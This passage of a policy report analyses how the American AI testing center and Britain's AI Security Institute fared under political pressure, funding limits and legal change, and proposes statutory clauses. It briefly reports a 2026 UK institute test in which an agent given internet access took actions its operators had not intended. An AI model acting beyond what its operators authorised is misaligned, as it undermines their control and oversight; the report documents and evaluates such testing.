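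The lower figure, $10 million, is the better guide to the center's prospects. The loan covers two years, after which the center's funding will return to that level unless Congress appropriates more. Transformer reported that a House bill would raise the funding to $20 million.

### Which cause did what

Partisan attacks best explain the center's 2025 renaming. Lutnick used the critics' word, "censorship", and the new name dropped "safety", which critics associated with control. The attacks changed the center's public description much more than its tasks. Nobody in the administration is on record citing censorship as the reason for the removal of Burns, the halt to publication or the move to the White House, so it would be a mistake to count those as wins for the campaign.

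The dispute with Anthropic is the most likely reason for Burns's removal. It is partly connected to the partisan attack, because Senator Cruz and others had spent two years describing Anthropic, its early investors and the institute's staff as one network. An official who believed that would have been quicker to see a former Anthropic researcher as an opponent. But the immediate dispute was over the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and it would probably have led to Burns's removal even if nobody had accused the institute of censorship.

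The public record does not show whether the halt was meant to protect security or to spare American companies embarrassment. The security explanation has real support. The June order set up a classified process, and a public report on how well an unreleased model can break into networks could help an attacker choose tools. The center kept publicly describing the hacking skills of Chinese models, but this may be because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test, so the report told attackers little they could not learn themselves. A wish to spare American companies embarrassment would produce the same pattern, and the records that might settle the question are among those the government is withholding or has not published.

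Rivalry inside the administration explains most of the rest. The center was marginal in June because more powerful officials wanted to make the decision, and the plan to move its leaders grew out of friction between the White House and Commerce. Lutnick, who had accused Biden's institute of serving censorship, then had to compete with other offices for control of its successor. That competition was a kind of success for the center, because officials would not have sought control of a body they did not value.

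No law blocked any of these pressures. The White House could remove a director in four days and suppress a series of reports without asking Congress. Whatever the motive, a statute would have given the center's supporters a legal basis for objecting.

### The testing center on the five measures

The center has survived, and in July Transformer wrote that it "isn't under threat" but had been sidelined. Congress still hasn't established it by statute, so its survival depends on the commerce secretary finding it useful.

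The center has also continued to test models, write guidance and evaluate Chinese systems, and since June it has done more of this alongside the security agencies. Other agencies have taken over classified testing of hacking ability, which is arguably the most important part of the work, though the center had led only unclassified tests.

The center's record of keeping staff is mixed. Christiano has kept his job, which matters because he had drawn more personal criticism than anyone else on the staff. But the Associated Press reports unspecified departures, and the center has had no permanent head since July. Anyone at a leading AI company who considers a job there will know that they could lose it within days because of a past employer, which could hurt recruitment for years.

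The center's independence has suffered most. In 2024 it could publish its findings on two leading American companies' models, but in late 2026 it apparently no longer can, and its officials may be answering informally to the president's staff. The center never had legal protection against this, but its superiors let it publish until June 2026.

Both parties seem to accept the center more than they did in 2024. Budd defended its research, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it a permanent part of NIST. The Trump administration has run it for almost two years, so Republicans would find it awkward to call it a Biden project. The risk now is that Democrats will turn against it. Democratic secretaries of state came to distrust CISA once they thought it served the president, and Democrats could likewise come to distrust a center that reports quietly to the White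 House and withholds its findings on American companies.

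## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023–2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was set up in the same month as the American testing center and does much the same work, but it still publishes its findings on American models. It has also continued its work through a change of governing party and a change of name. This makes it a useful comparison, but a large limitation is that it has not faced a British campaign to discredit it on the American scale.

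### Founded by one party, kept by the other

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for having a public body test AI models: companies checked their own models without a common standard, and only governments could run some national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. Labour ministers could accept both reasons as easily as Conservative ministers could.

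By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and was publishing results from tests of models already on the market. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the models' ability to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards. The institute had also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use, and appointed Jade Leung as chief technology officer.

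Labour won the general election that July and left the institute in place. Leung stayed, and on the institute's first anniversary she and Oliver Ilott, then the director, published *Our First Year*. It began with Sunak's summit, where world leaders had concluded that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". After January 2025, an official at the American institute could hardly have begun a review with Biden's executive order. Labour has since replaced Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham as prime minister, and the institute survived that change too.

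### From "Safety" to "Security"

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that the new name fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (UK Parliament, 2025). The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

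Kyle also told the Commons that the team had "always focused on" these priorities (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That was true of the tests in the May 2024 report but not of the institute's original aims. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the 2023 goal of exploring all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The new scope therefore dropped bias and misinformation, which the Conservatives had included.

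Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through programs such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" and thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. His concern is reasonable, because a program that supports outside projects does not do the job of a permanent team with access to the models.

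The institute also gained work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticized the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, warning that using the most advanced models in defense brings its own security risks.

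Kyle said the change was meant to meet public expectations of such a body. MacKenzie pointed out in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that it came just after a summit where US Vice President JD Vance had criticized AI safety efforts. The timing suggests that the sentence about freedom of speech was partly aimed at Washington, but no minister has said so. Unlike Howard Lutnick, who renamed the American institute four months later, Kyle did not accuse the British institute's founders of anything.

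The institute continued to do some work related to speech after it was renamed. It has since published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. A hostile politician could describe either project as the government taking an interest in what people believe.

### What it still publishes

In a 2026 evaluation, the AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at cyberattack skills. It matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

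The gap between closed and open models gives network defenders a rough measure of how long they have to prepare, because a company can refuse requests or ban accounts on a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one. The finding agrees fairly well with the American center's July report on GLM-5.2. But the British researchers also compare leading closed models, most of them American, with one another over time, which the center no longer seems to do in public.

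The AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited the institute's May finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also covered an embarrassing incident from the summer of 2026, when an agent deliberately given internet access in one of the institute's own tests took actions its operators had not intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. By contrast, officials at the Global Engagement Center would not call a $100,000 grant a mistake.

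### Money and staff

In June 2026, UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In July, Transformer put the institute's total staff at more than three times the American center's. Congress gives the center $10 million a year.

British funding is also more predictable. The 2025 Spending Review, which sets budgets for several years, pledged the institute £240 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million, but that covers cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

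### Close to the prime minister, without legal powers

Leung was already both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's technology chief when it published its first report on AI trends in December 2025. On September 23, 2026, she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, are now planning how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

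These links help the institute get the government's attention. On November 29, 2026, its two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcribed in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026) and had the institute publish the letter that afternoon. The American center did not get this kind of attention in June 2026. But Burnham wanted this letter published, so the episode doesn't show that the institute could publish one he disliked.

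The institute has no power over the companies whose models it tests. They share unreleased models voluntarily and could easily stop. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners.

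Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House dropped its request after 17 days. On October 12, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models.

A statute might have helped, and Labour had promised one. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, says the government promised to make it a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a government blueprint from early 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also said ministers were drafting a bill on the public safety risks of the most advanced AI. No such law has followed. In a letter of September 23, 2026, Narayan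 (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far any rules should go. Burnham's announcements on November 30 included a new Cabinet committee on AI, but no statute for the institute.

The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to obtain models. Such a power would be limited because most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British courts. A company could also respond by launching later in Britain or not at all.

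### Closeness to the companies

Because it depends on goodwill, the institute may also be reluctant to offend the companies. Its staff includes former OpenAI and Google employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. The government announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on AI and economic growth on the same day, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

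In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, Onwurah complained of a "clear conflict of interest" at ARIA, a research funder separate from the institute. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. The letter contains no accusation against the institute, but in Britain, as in America, a small group of people moves between government and the AI companies.

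The best answer to this criticism is the institute's record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, though outsiders can't tell what it found but agreed not to disclose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access, partly by helping to set requirements for private testing firms. That would make it less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but would also give it less contact with the newest models.

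### Why its course has been steadier

Support from both main parties clearly helped in July 2024, when a new government could have closed the institute without passing a law. The American center also has supporters in both parties, and they did not prevent the halt to publication, but the British institute's supporters have included the prime minister.

Another explanation is that nobody has attacked the institute very hard. Its critics have wanted it to do more work on bias or have more power, which is almost the reverse of what Senator Cruz wanted. If this is the main reason, the institute's record is poor evidence of how it would cope with the subpoenas and lawsuits that wore down Stanford's center.

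Avoiding disputes about speech explains less than one might expect about why the British institute faced no large campaign. Its stated aims included misinformation for its first 15 months, until February 2025, and it faced no such campaign in that time. The American institute was accused of censorship even though it published no tests of political speech. Ruling the subject out may still protect the British institute from future critics, and it meant giving up little testing.

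Close ties to security agencies have had opposite effects in Britain and the United States. GCHQ's cyber experts work alongside the British institute, while the NSA and other American agencies took over the most sensitive testing. Whether the agencies need the testers may matter more than how close the two are. A large budget makes the testers more useful to the agencies and explains how much work the British institute can do, but the American center published its tests of Claude and o1 with far less money.

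A British report on a weak safeguard seldom embarrasses a British company, because most leading developers are foreign. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Governments may find it easier to publicize the faults of foreign products, as the American center still does with Chinese ones. But a foreign government can ask its companies to stop cooperating.

We can't separate these explanations with only the British case, and several probably depend on one another. Ministers of both parties might have been less generous to the institute if it had spent its first year in a fight over censorship.

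### Has it withstood anything?

UK AISI does better than any of the American bodies on the five measures. It still exists under a slightly different name, but as a directorate of a government department it could lose its place in a reorganization. Its core testing has grown, but it no longer works on bias. It has kept Leung and tripled its technical team, even though its directors have changed and it pays less than the companies do.

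The institute's independence depends on custom. Ministers have let it publish awkward findings, including some about its own failure, but no law requires the next minister to do the same.

The institute does best on acceptance within the UK. The Commons committee that called its work "invaluable" has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Abroad, the institute also needs the US administration's consent, which it lost for 17 days in autumn 2026.

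## Mandate design: law, budget, powers and reporting lines

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute and has fared better than CISA, which has one. A law is therefore not enough to protect an institution, and it may not be necessary where ministers want the work done. But in the United States, a new president can quickly replace the officials who supported a body. The American cases show fairly clearly what each part of a mandate can and can't protect.

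### Order, charter or statute

A department charter offers the least protection. Secretary Mayorkas created the Disinformation Governance Board by signing its charter in February 2022, and DHS ended it that August without asking Congress. An executive order offers little more. The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of the order behind it, but only because the Commerce Department still wanted it and AI companies were willing to keep cooperating.

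The Global Engagement Center is the most useful comparison because its work continued for a while after the statute authorizing it expired. The center survived nearly two years of House investigations while it had a statute, but its successor, which had none, lasted less than four months. The new administration was also far more hostile, so the statute doesn't explain the whole difference. But because the successor had no statute, Secretary Rubio could close it without asking Congress.

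Creating an agency by statute does not necessarily protect its programs, as CISA shows. Congress established CISA by law, but its election assistance rested largely on Secretary Johnson's 2017 designation of election infrastructure as critical infrastructure and on agreements that CISA could end by letter. Officials could therefore drop most of the election program without changing the law.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of the federal agencies he studied, all created between 1946 and 1997, had ended, contrary to the old belief that government agencies live forever. The risk was greatest when an agency's political opponents came to power. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), Lewis found that agencies lasted longer when they were insulated from the president by features such as a place outside the cabinet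 departments, a governing board or fixed terms for leaders.

Lewis's results fit the American cases but have some limitations. Congress may insulate the agencies it values most, which might have lasted anyway. The data also measure only whether an agency survived, so a weakened agency like today's CISA would count as a success. The figures come from a period when presidents mostly accepted that they could not fire the heads of independent commissions at will.

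### Money and end dates

Congress funds most federal bodies in two steps. An authorization creates a program and usually suggests how much it should receive, and a separate appropriation provides the money, normally for a year. The testing center has received appropriations without an authorization. It got $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its small budget continued under a new president. But Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for 2026, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

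The unpaid EI-ISAC money is the main evidence against relying on a budget line. Congress's instruction to resume support was in a report accompanying the budget, which agencies usually follow but are not legally required to. The EI-ISAC would have had a stronger claim if the law itself had named it and specified a sum. Before Congress's instruction, the sharing centers had depended on an agreement with CISA, an even weaker basis for support.

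A sunset clause ended the Global Engagement Center. Such clauses are meant to make skeptical lawmakers more willing to vote for a new body and to give Congress a chance to demand answers, and Representative McCaul used the approaching deadline to demand them. But the deadline fell in December 2024, weeks after a presidential election, and opponents only had to let it pass. It would be safer to put the end date on the authorized funding and leave the body in place, since Congress often keeps funding programs whose authorizations have expired. Lawmakers would still review the body regularly, but it would not close if they failed to agree.

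### Testing products or judging speech

The testing center's experience supports limiting a mandate to products. Its critics could not point to a published test of political opinions, and its work continued after the secretary repeated their charge. CISA scanned networks but also passed voters' posts to platforms, and the scanning did not protect it from political attack. The law restricted the Global Engagement Center to foreign propaganda, but its staff still recommended a rater of American news sites to Zoom. Somebody needs to enforce a mandate's legal limits when the office chooses grantees and partners.

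The Trump administration has itself brought speech closer to the center's work. Its 2027 budget request would raise the center's total budget to $27 million. According to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), $5 million of the increase would pay the center to study the most advanced models and publish its evaluations, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". A center that tested whether models promote American values would be judging opinions, and a later Democratic administration could use the same budget line to test for its own values.

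In April 2026, the White House asked Congress to fund the center's publication of evaluations of advanced models. Two months later, the administration stopped the center from publishing them.

### Where the body sits

The center's place inside NIST gives it a scientific reputation and a publication process, but little standing in a dispute between cabinet members. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Energy, State or War departments. One reason is that the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding that an American product is dangerous.

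None of the cases clearly favors one kind of host. The State Department had experts on foreign propaganda and still closed its center. DHS had good reason to value election security but was not clearly a better host. Britain's institute sits in an ordinary department but has close links to the prime minister's office and GCHQ, which suggests that working relationships matter more than formal placement.

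The host agency's budget matters too. The 2027 request would cut NIST from $1,847 million to $854 million while nearly tripling the center's budget. About two-thirds of NIST's cut comes from leaving out one-time projects that Congress had added, so the request is less drastic than the totals make it look. But a tester inside a shrinking agency would still depend on that agency's laboratories, lawyers and administrators.

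### Appointing and removing the head after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump fired Chris Krebs from CISA for defending the 2020 election, and the White House removed Collin Burns from the testing center after four days. Congress traditionally guarded against such removals with laws allowing them only "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but it can no longer count on that protection.

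On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members served seven-year terms and could be removed only for cause. In March 2025, Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege misconduct. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's removal protection.

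On the same day as *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, because of that institution's distinct history. *Slaughter* also did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under another official whom the president appoints. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), older decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers, but *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question.

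The head of a testing center would probably be an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. Congress could also argue that such a center exercises no executive power. The Court said an agency exercises that power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", and the center cannot regulate or punish anyone. The argument is reasonable, but I would not design an institution around it, because the center sits inside a cabinet department and the majority named the Commerce Department as an example of what Congress could "commandeer" if it were free to restrict removals.

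The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has, and most of them suit a regulator better than a tester. Requiring Senate consent for a director could improve the choice, but CISA's director needs Senate confirmation, and the agency has had no confirmed director in Trump's second term. A quorum rule bars a commission from acting when too few members are present, and a supermajority rule forces the president's party to win over at least one member from the other side. Both rules restrain a body that might abuse its power by acting, but under either one a hostile president could stop a testing institute's work by leaving seats empty.

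Britain's institute has changed directors more than once without much visible harm. Keeping the technical staff may matter more. At the American center, Paul Christiano kept his job while two directors came and went.

### Publication and reputation

None of the institutions in these cases had a legal duty to publish its test results. The closest model is the inspector general, an internal auditor who must by law report to Congress on their own department. The State Department's inspector general published criticism of the Global Engagement Center in 2022, and DHS's inspector general published criticism of that department's disinformation work. This protection works only if the president respects it. In January 2025, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

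Daniel Carpenter's work on reputation explains why publication matters for an institution's survival as well as for the public. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter argued that the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won real freedom to make policy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when most American agencies did not, because they had developed unusual abilities and a reputation for them among many different groups. Politicians of either party therefore found it politically damaging to refuse them. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration, describes reputation as a set of beliefs about an organization's particular abilities, roles and duties, held by the audiences that deal with it.

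CISA built a good reputation with election officials, who could see the results of its scans. That reputation did not save its election security program, because the president cared more about what the agency had said in 2020. A testing institute that can't publish would find it harder to build such a reputation, since only companies and a few officials can judge its work. A duty to publish helps with both the legal protection that Lewis's findings favor and the reputation that Carpenter's favor, though no statute can provide the reputation itself.

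### The bills for the American center

Three proposals from 2026 would write the center into law. The details of the AI Security and Innovation Act come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the June committee meeting.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 |
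|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the section on the center |
| Main duties | Test American and foreign models; support voluntary standards | Test models; write voluntary standards; license private auditors | Develop voluntary practices, testing methods and tools for labeling AI content |
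| Head | Commerce secretary appoints | Commerce secretary appoints | No separate head; NIST's director sets up the center |
| End date for the center | Five years after enactment | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the section on the center |

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with sponsors from both parties, and the committee approved it unanimously a week later. At that meeting Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment for $100 million. Transformer reported that a House rule blocked any figure above the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources".

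Some of the bill's clauses respond to the center's recent troubles. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center's head had no such right in June 2026. The bill doesn't list misinformation, bias or the labeling of AI content among the center's duties. It also rules out regulatory power and lets the center work with foreign counterparts such as Britain's.

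The bill's weaknesses are its publication rules and its sunset clause. The director "may" publish evaluations, so an order not to publish them would break no law. Information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to its release. Like the Global Engagement Center, the new center would expire unless Congress renewed it. Its term would be five years, so if the bill became law in 2027, the center would expire in 2032, a presidential election year.

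The Great American AI Act is the much larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan that worried the Cato Institute. It would require companies that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and undergo checks by licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. The fees would make the center less dependent on annual appropriations but more dependent on the companies.

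Two sections of the draft respond to Senator Cruz's complaints. One would have the commerce secretary study whether government pressures AI companies over content, and the other would require outside fellows to certify that they will not do work reserved for government employees. The certificate would not disclose to the public who pays a fellow, which was the stronger part of Cruz's complaint.

The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Most Democrats thought this too broad, and Transformer wrote in July that the provision had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. The sponsors tried to pass parts of the draft separately. On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced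 AI*).

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would give the center a long list of functions, from protecting AI systems against cyberattack to listing priority occupations for job training. One is developing tools to detect and label AI-made content, which critics could again call a step toward policing speech. Under the bill's unusually strict secrecy clause, a company decides which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the center may see that material. Read literally, the clause would keep company secrets from the White House, but also from the security agencies that now do the most sensitive testing.

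A fourth bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) by California Democrat Ted Lieu, has one clause worth copying, which would let employees and outsiders report breaches of scientific integrity confidentially and anonymously. But the bill authorizes only $10 million for a single year and creates the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so in a year without funding the center could exist in law but be unable to operate.

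None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows no action on Obernolte's bill after the June committee vote. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will control the next Congress after the November elections, which should make a larger budget more likely and an override of state laws less likely. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The center may therefore become one part of a larger and more contested bill, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

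### Bodies outside government

A commerce secretary cannot dismiss the director of a university center or nonprofit. A federally funded research center, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is an intermediate design. A private organization runs it under a long-term contract with a government agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, mainly to offer higher pay, because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries. Researchers would also be free to publish. But recent centers took about 18 months to set up, and this one would still need annual appropriations. The contract would make it harder for the department to block a report quietly, but the department could still end the arrangement.

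Stanford's experience suggests that an outside body should settle three things before anyone attacks it, starting with what records it keeps. Public universities must answer requests under state law. Private bodies mostly escape such requests, since the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does not generally reach a contractor's own files, but both kinds must obey a valid subpoena. The Election Integrity Partnership's complete log of tickets helped to defeat Jill Hines's lawsuit, so keeping as few records as possible would have been a mistake. A better policy is to record decisions and the reasons for them but leave out the names of students and junior staff. An organization must adopt any schedule for deleting files early, because it may not delete relevant files once it expects a lawsuit or subpoena.

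Staff also need a written promise of legal defense. Stanford kept paying for Renée DiResta's defense after she lost her job there, but people on fixed contracts should not have to rely on an employer's goodwill. The promise should cover students and former employees, and it should apply to congressional interviews as well as lawsuits. The Justice Department usually defends government testers who are sued over their official work, but it can decline if it decides that defending them is not in the interest of the United States, and a hostile administration could use that discretion.

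Legal bills like Stanford's would bankrupt many small nonprofits. Funders could include a legal reserve in each grant or share the cost of a common defense fund, and the Knight Institute already offers free legal help. A body with only one donor should ask that donor about legal costs before it starts work on anything contested.

### Six clauses and four attacks

If Congress used these lessons to create an American testing institute, here called the Model Testing Office, the law might contain six clauses.

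1. Congress establishes the Office in the Commerce Department. Only an act of Congress may close it, merge it or transfer its duties.
2. The Office tests AI models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and for actions that their operators did not authorize. It may not rate a model's opinions or ask a company to restrict lawful speech.
3. The Treasury shall pay the Office $40 million every October 1. The money stays available until the Office spends it.
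4. The commerce secretary appoints the director. Anyone who removes the director must give the Office's two oversight committees in Congress written reasons 30 days in advance. The senior career scientist acts as director until the secretary appoints a successor.
5. The director shall publish every evaluation of a released model, American or foreign, within 60 days. The director may leave out details that would help an attacker, but must say so and send the committees the full text. Any member of the public may sue to enforce this duty.
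6. The Office shall publish a quarterly log of its contacts with companies about their models, without trade secrets, and shall answer a committee's request for records within 60 days.

Clause 3 makes it harder for an administration to cut the money by removing the need for a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a similar arrangement, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In early 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to ask for its next payment, so clause 3 has the Treasury pay without a request. An unwilling executive could still freeze hiring or put the staff on leave, as officials did with CISA's election advisers, leaving the money unspent. The clause would also be the hardest to pass, since House rules kept the center's actual bill at $20 million.

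Clause 4 does little to keep a director in the job, and mainly makes removal politically harder. It doesn't list permitted reasons for removal, because a court might strike down such a list after *Slaughter*. Under the clause, the White House would have had to explain Burns's removal in writing and wait a month, and a career scientist would have run the Office in the meantime. But an administration could ignore the notice requirement, as Trump did with the inspectors general, or remove the career scientist too.

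An order to stop publishing would meet more resistance. Because the House bill says only "may", nobody could sue under it over an unpublished report. Clause 5 creates a legal right to the information, and in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a law entitled them to see. Clause 5 would have made the June 2026 halt plainly illegal. The executive could best get around it by classifying the results or sending the most important tests to the NSA, as Trump's June order did with tests of hacking ability. The Justice Department has also long objected to laws that let officials report to Congress without the administration's approval, so the full text might never reach the committees.

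A subpoena is a different problem because it usually comes from Congress. A FOIA exemption like the one in the House bill keeps company files from the public, but FOIA does not authorize withholding information from Congress. Courts also rarely block a committee's subpoena, so Clause 6 does not try to resist one. A committee looking for censorship would find a published log and a law that forbids rating opinions. It could still misread an entry, as critics did with the EIP's 22 million tweets, but the Office could answer with its own records the same day. If the administration wanted to hide something from a friendly committee, it could miss the 60-day deadline and leave Congress to go to court.

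Clauses 2 and 6 would be the most reliable because they depend mainly on the Office's own conduct. Clause 1 protects strongly against closure, though a secretary could leave the Office open with almost no staff.

### Does insulation weaken democratic control?

The strongest case against such clauses is in Roberts's opinion. He argues that officials whom the president can't direct are accountable to nobody the voters chose, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that shared executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also argues that agencies free from the president often end up serving Congress. Many people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted him to end what they saw as censorship by officials, and a law that barred him from touching CISA would have frustrated them for reasons they never accepted.

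Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887 and that the historical record on removal was much less clear than the majority claimed. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the California Law Review, notes that in 1988 even the conservative Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that the power to fire commissioners at will could threaten a commission's independence. These are good arguments about regulators, but they did not prevail, and a testing institute doesn't depend on them.

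Under the six clauses, the president could still remove the director and ignore every test result, but could not hide the results of ordinary tests or quietly close the Office. Voters can't hold a president responsible for a dangerous model if the government's findings about it are secret, so the duty to publish serves the same accountability that Roberts wants. Clause 3 is harder to defend on these grounds, because annual budgets are one of the main ways elected lawmakers control officials. A payment that ended after five years unless Congress renewed it would be a fair compromise.

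The reply also weakens as a body gains power. An office that only measures models can reasonably claim some independence from politicians. The Great American AI Act would have the center license the auditors of the largest AI companies, and a bad licensing decision could cost a firm a great deal of money. Elected officials would have a much better claim to control that work.

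## Framing: names, leaders and replies to attacks

Officials can choose what to call an institution, who speaks for it and how to answer an accusation without a new law. These choices probably matter most in an institution's first weeks, when few people have an opinion of it. The American cases give little reason to think these choices can save a body that a president has decided to weaken.

### Names and wording

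The word "governance" in the disinformation board's name did more harm than any other word these institutions chose. But a dull name offers little protection. Critics called both the Global Engagement Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency censors, although the first name was vague and the second emphasized security. In 2025 the Commerce Department chose the word "standards" for its AI center's name. The word describes NIST's usual work well, but it can suggest binding rules, which the center has no power to write.

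No published experiment seems to have described the same AI institute to people under different names. In a related test, GovAI, the British nonprofit that Senator Cruz wanted the Justice Department to investigate, asked Americans whether "AI", "robots" or both should be carefully managed. The choice of term made no difference to the answers (GovAI, *Appendix C*).

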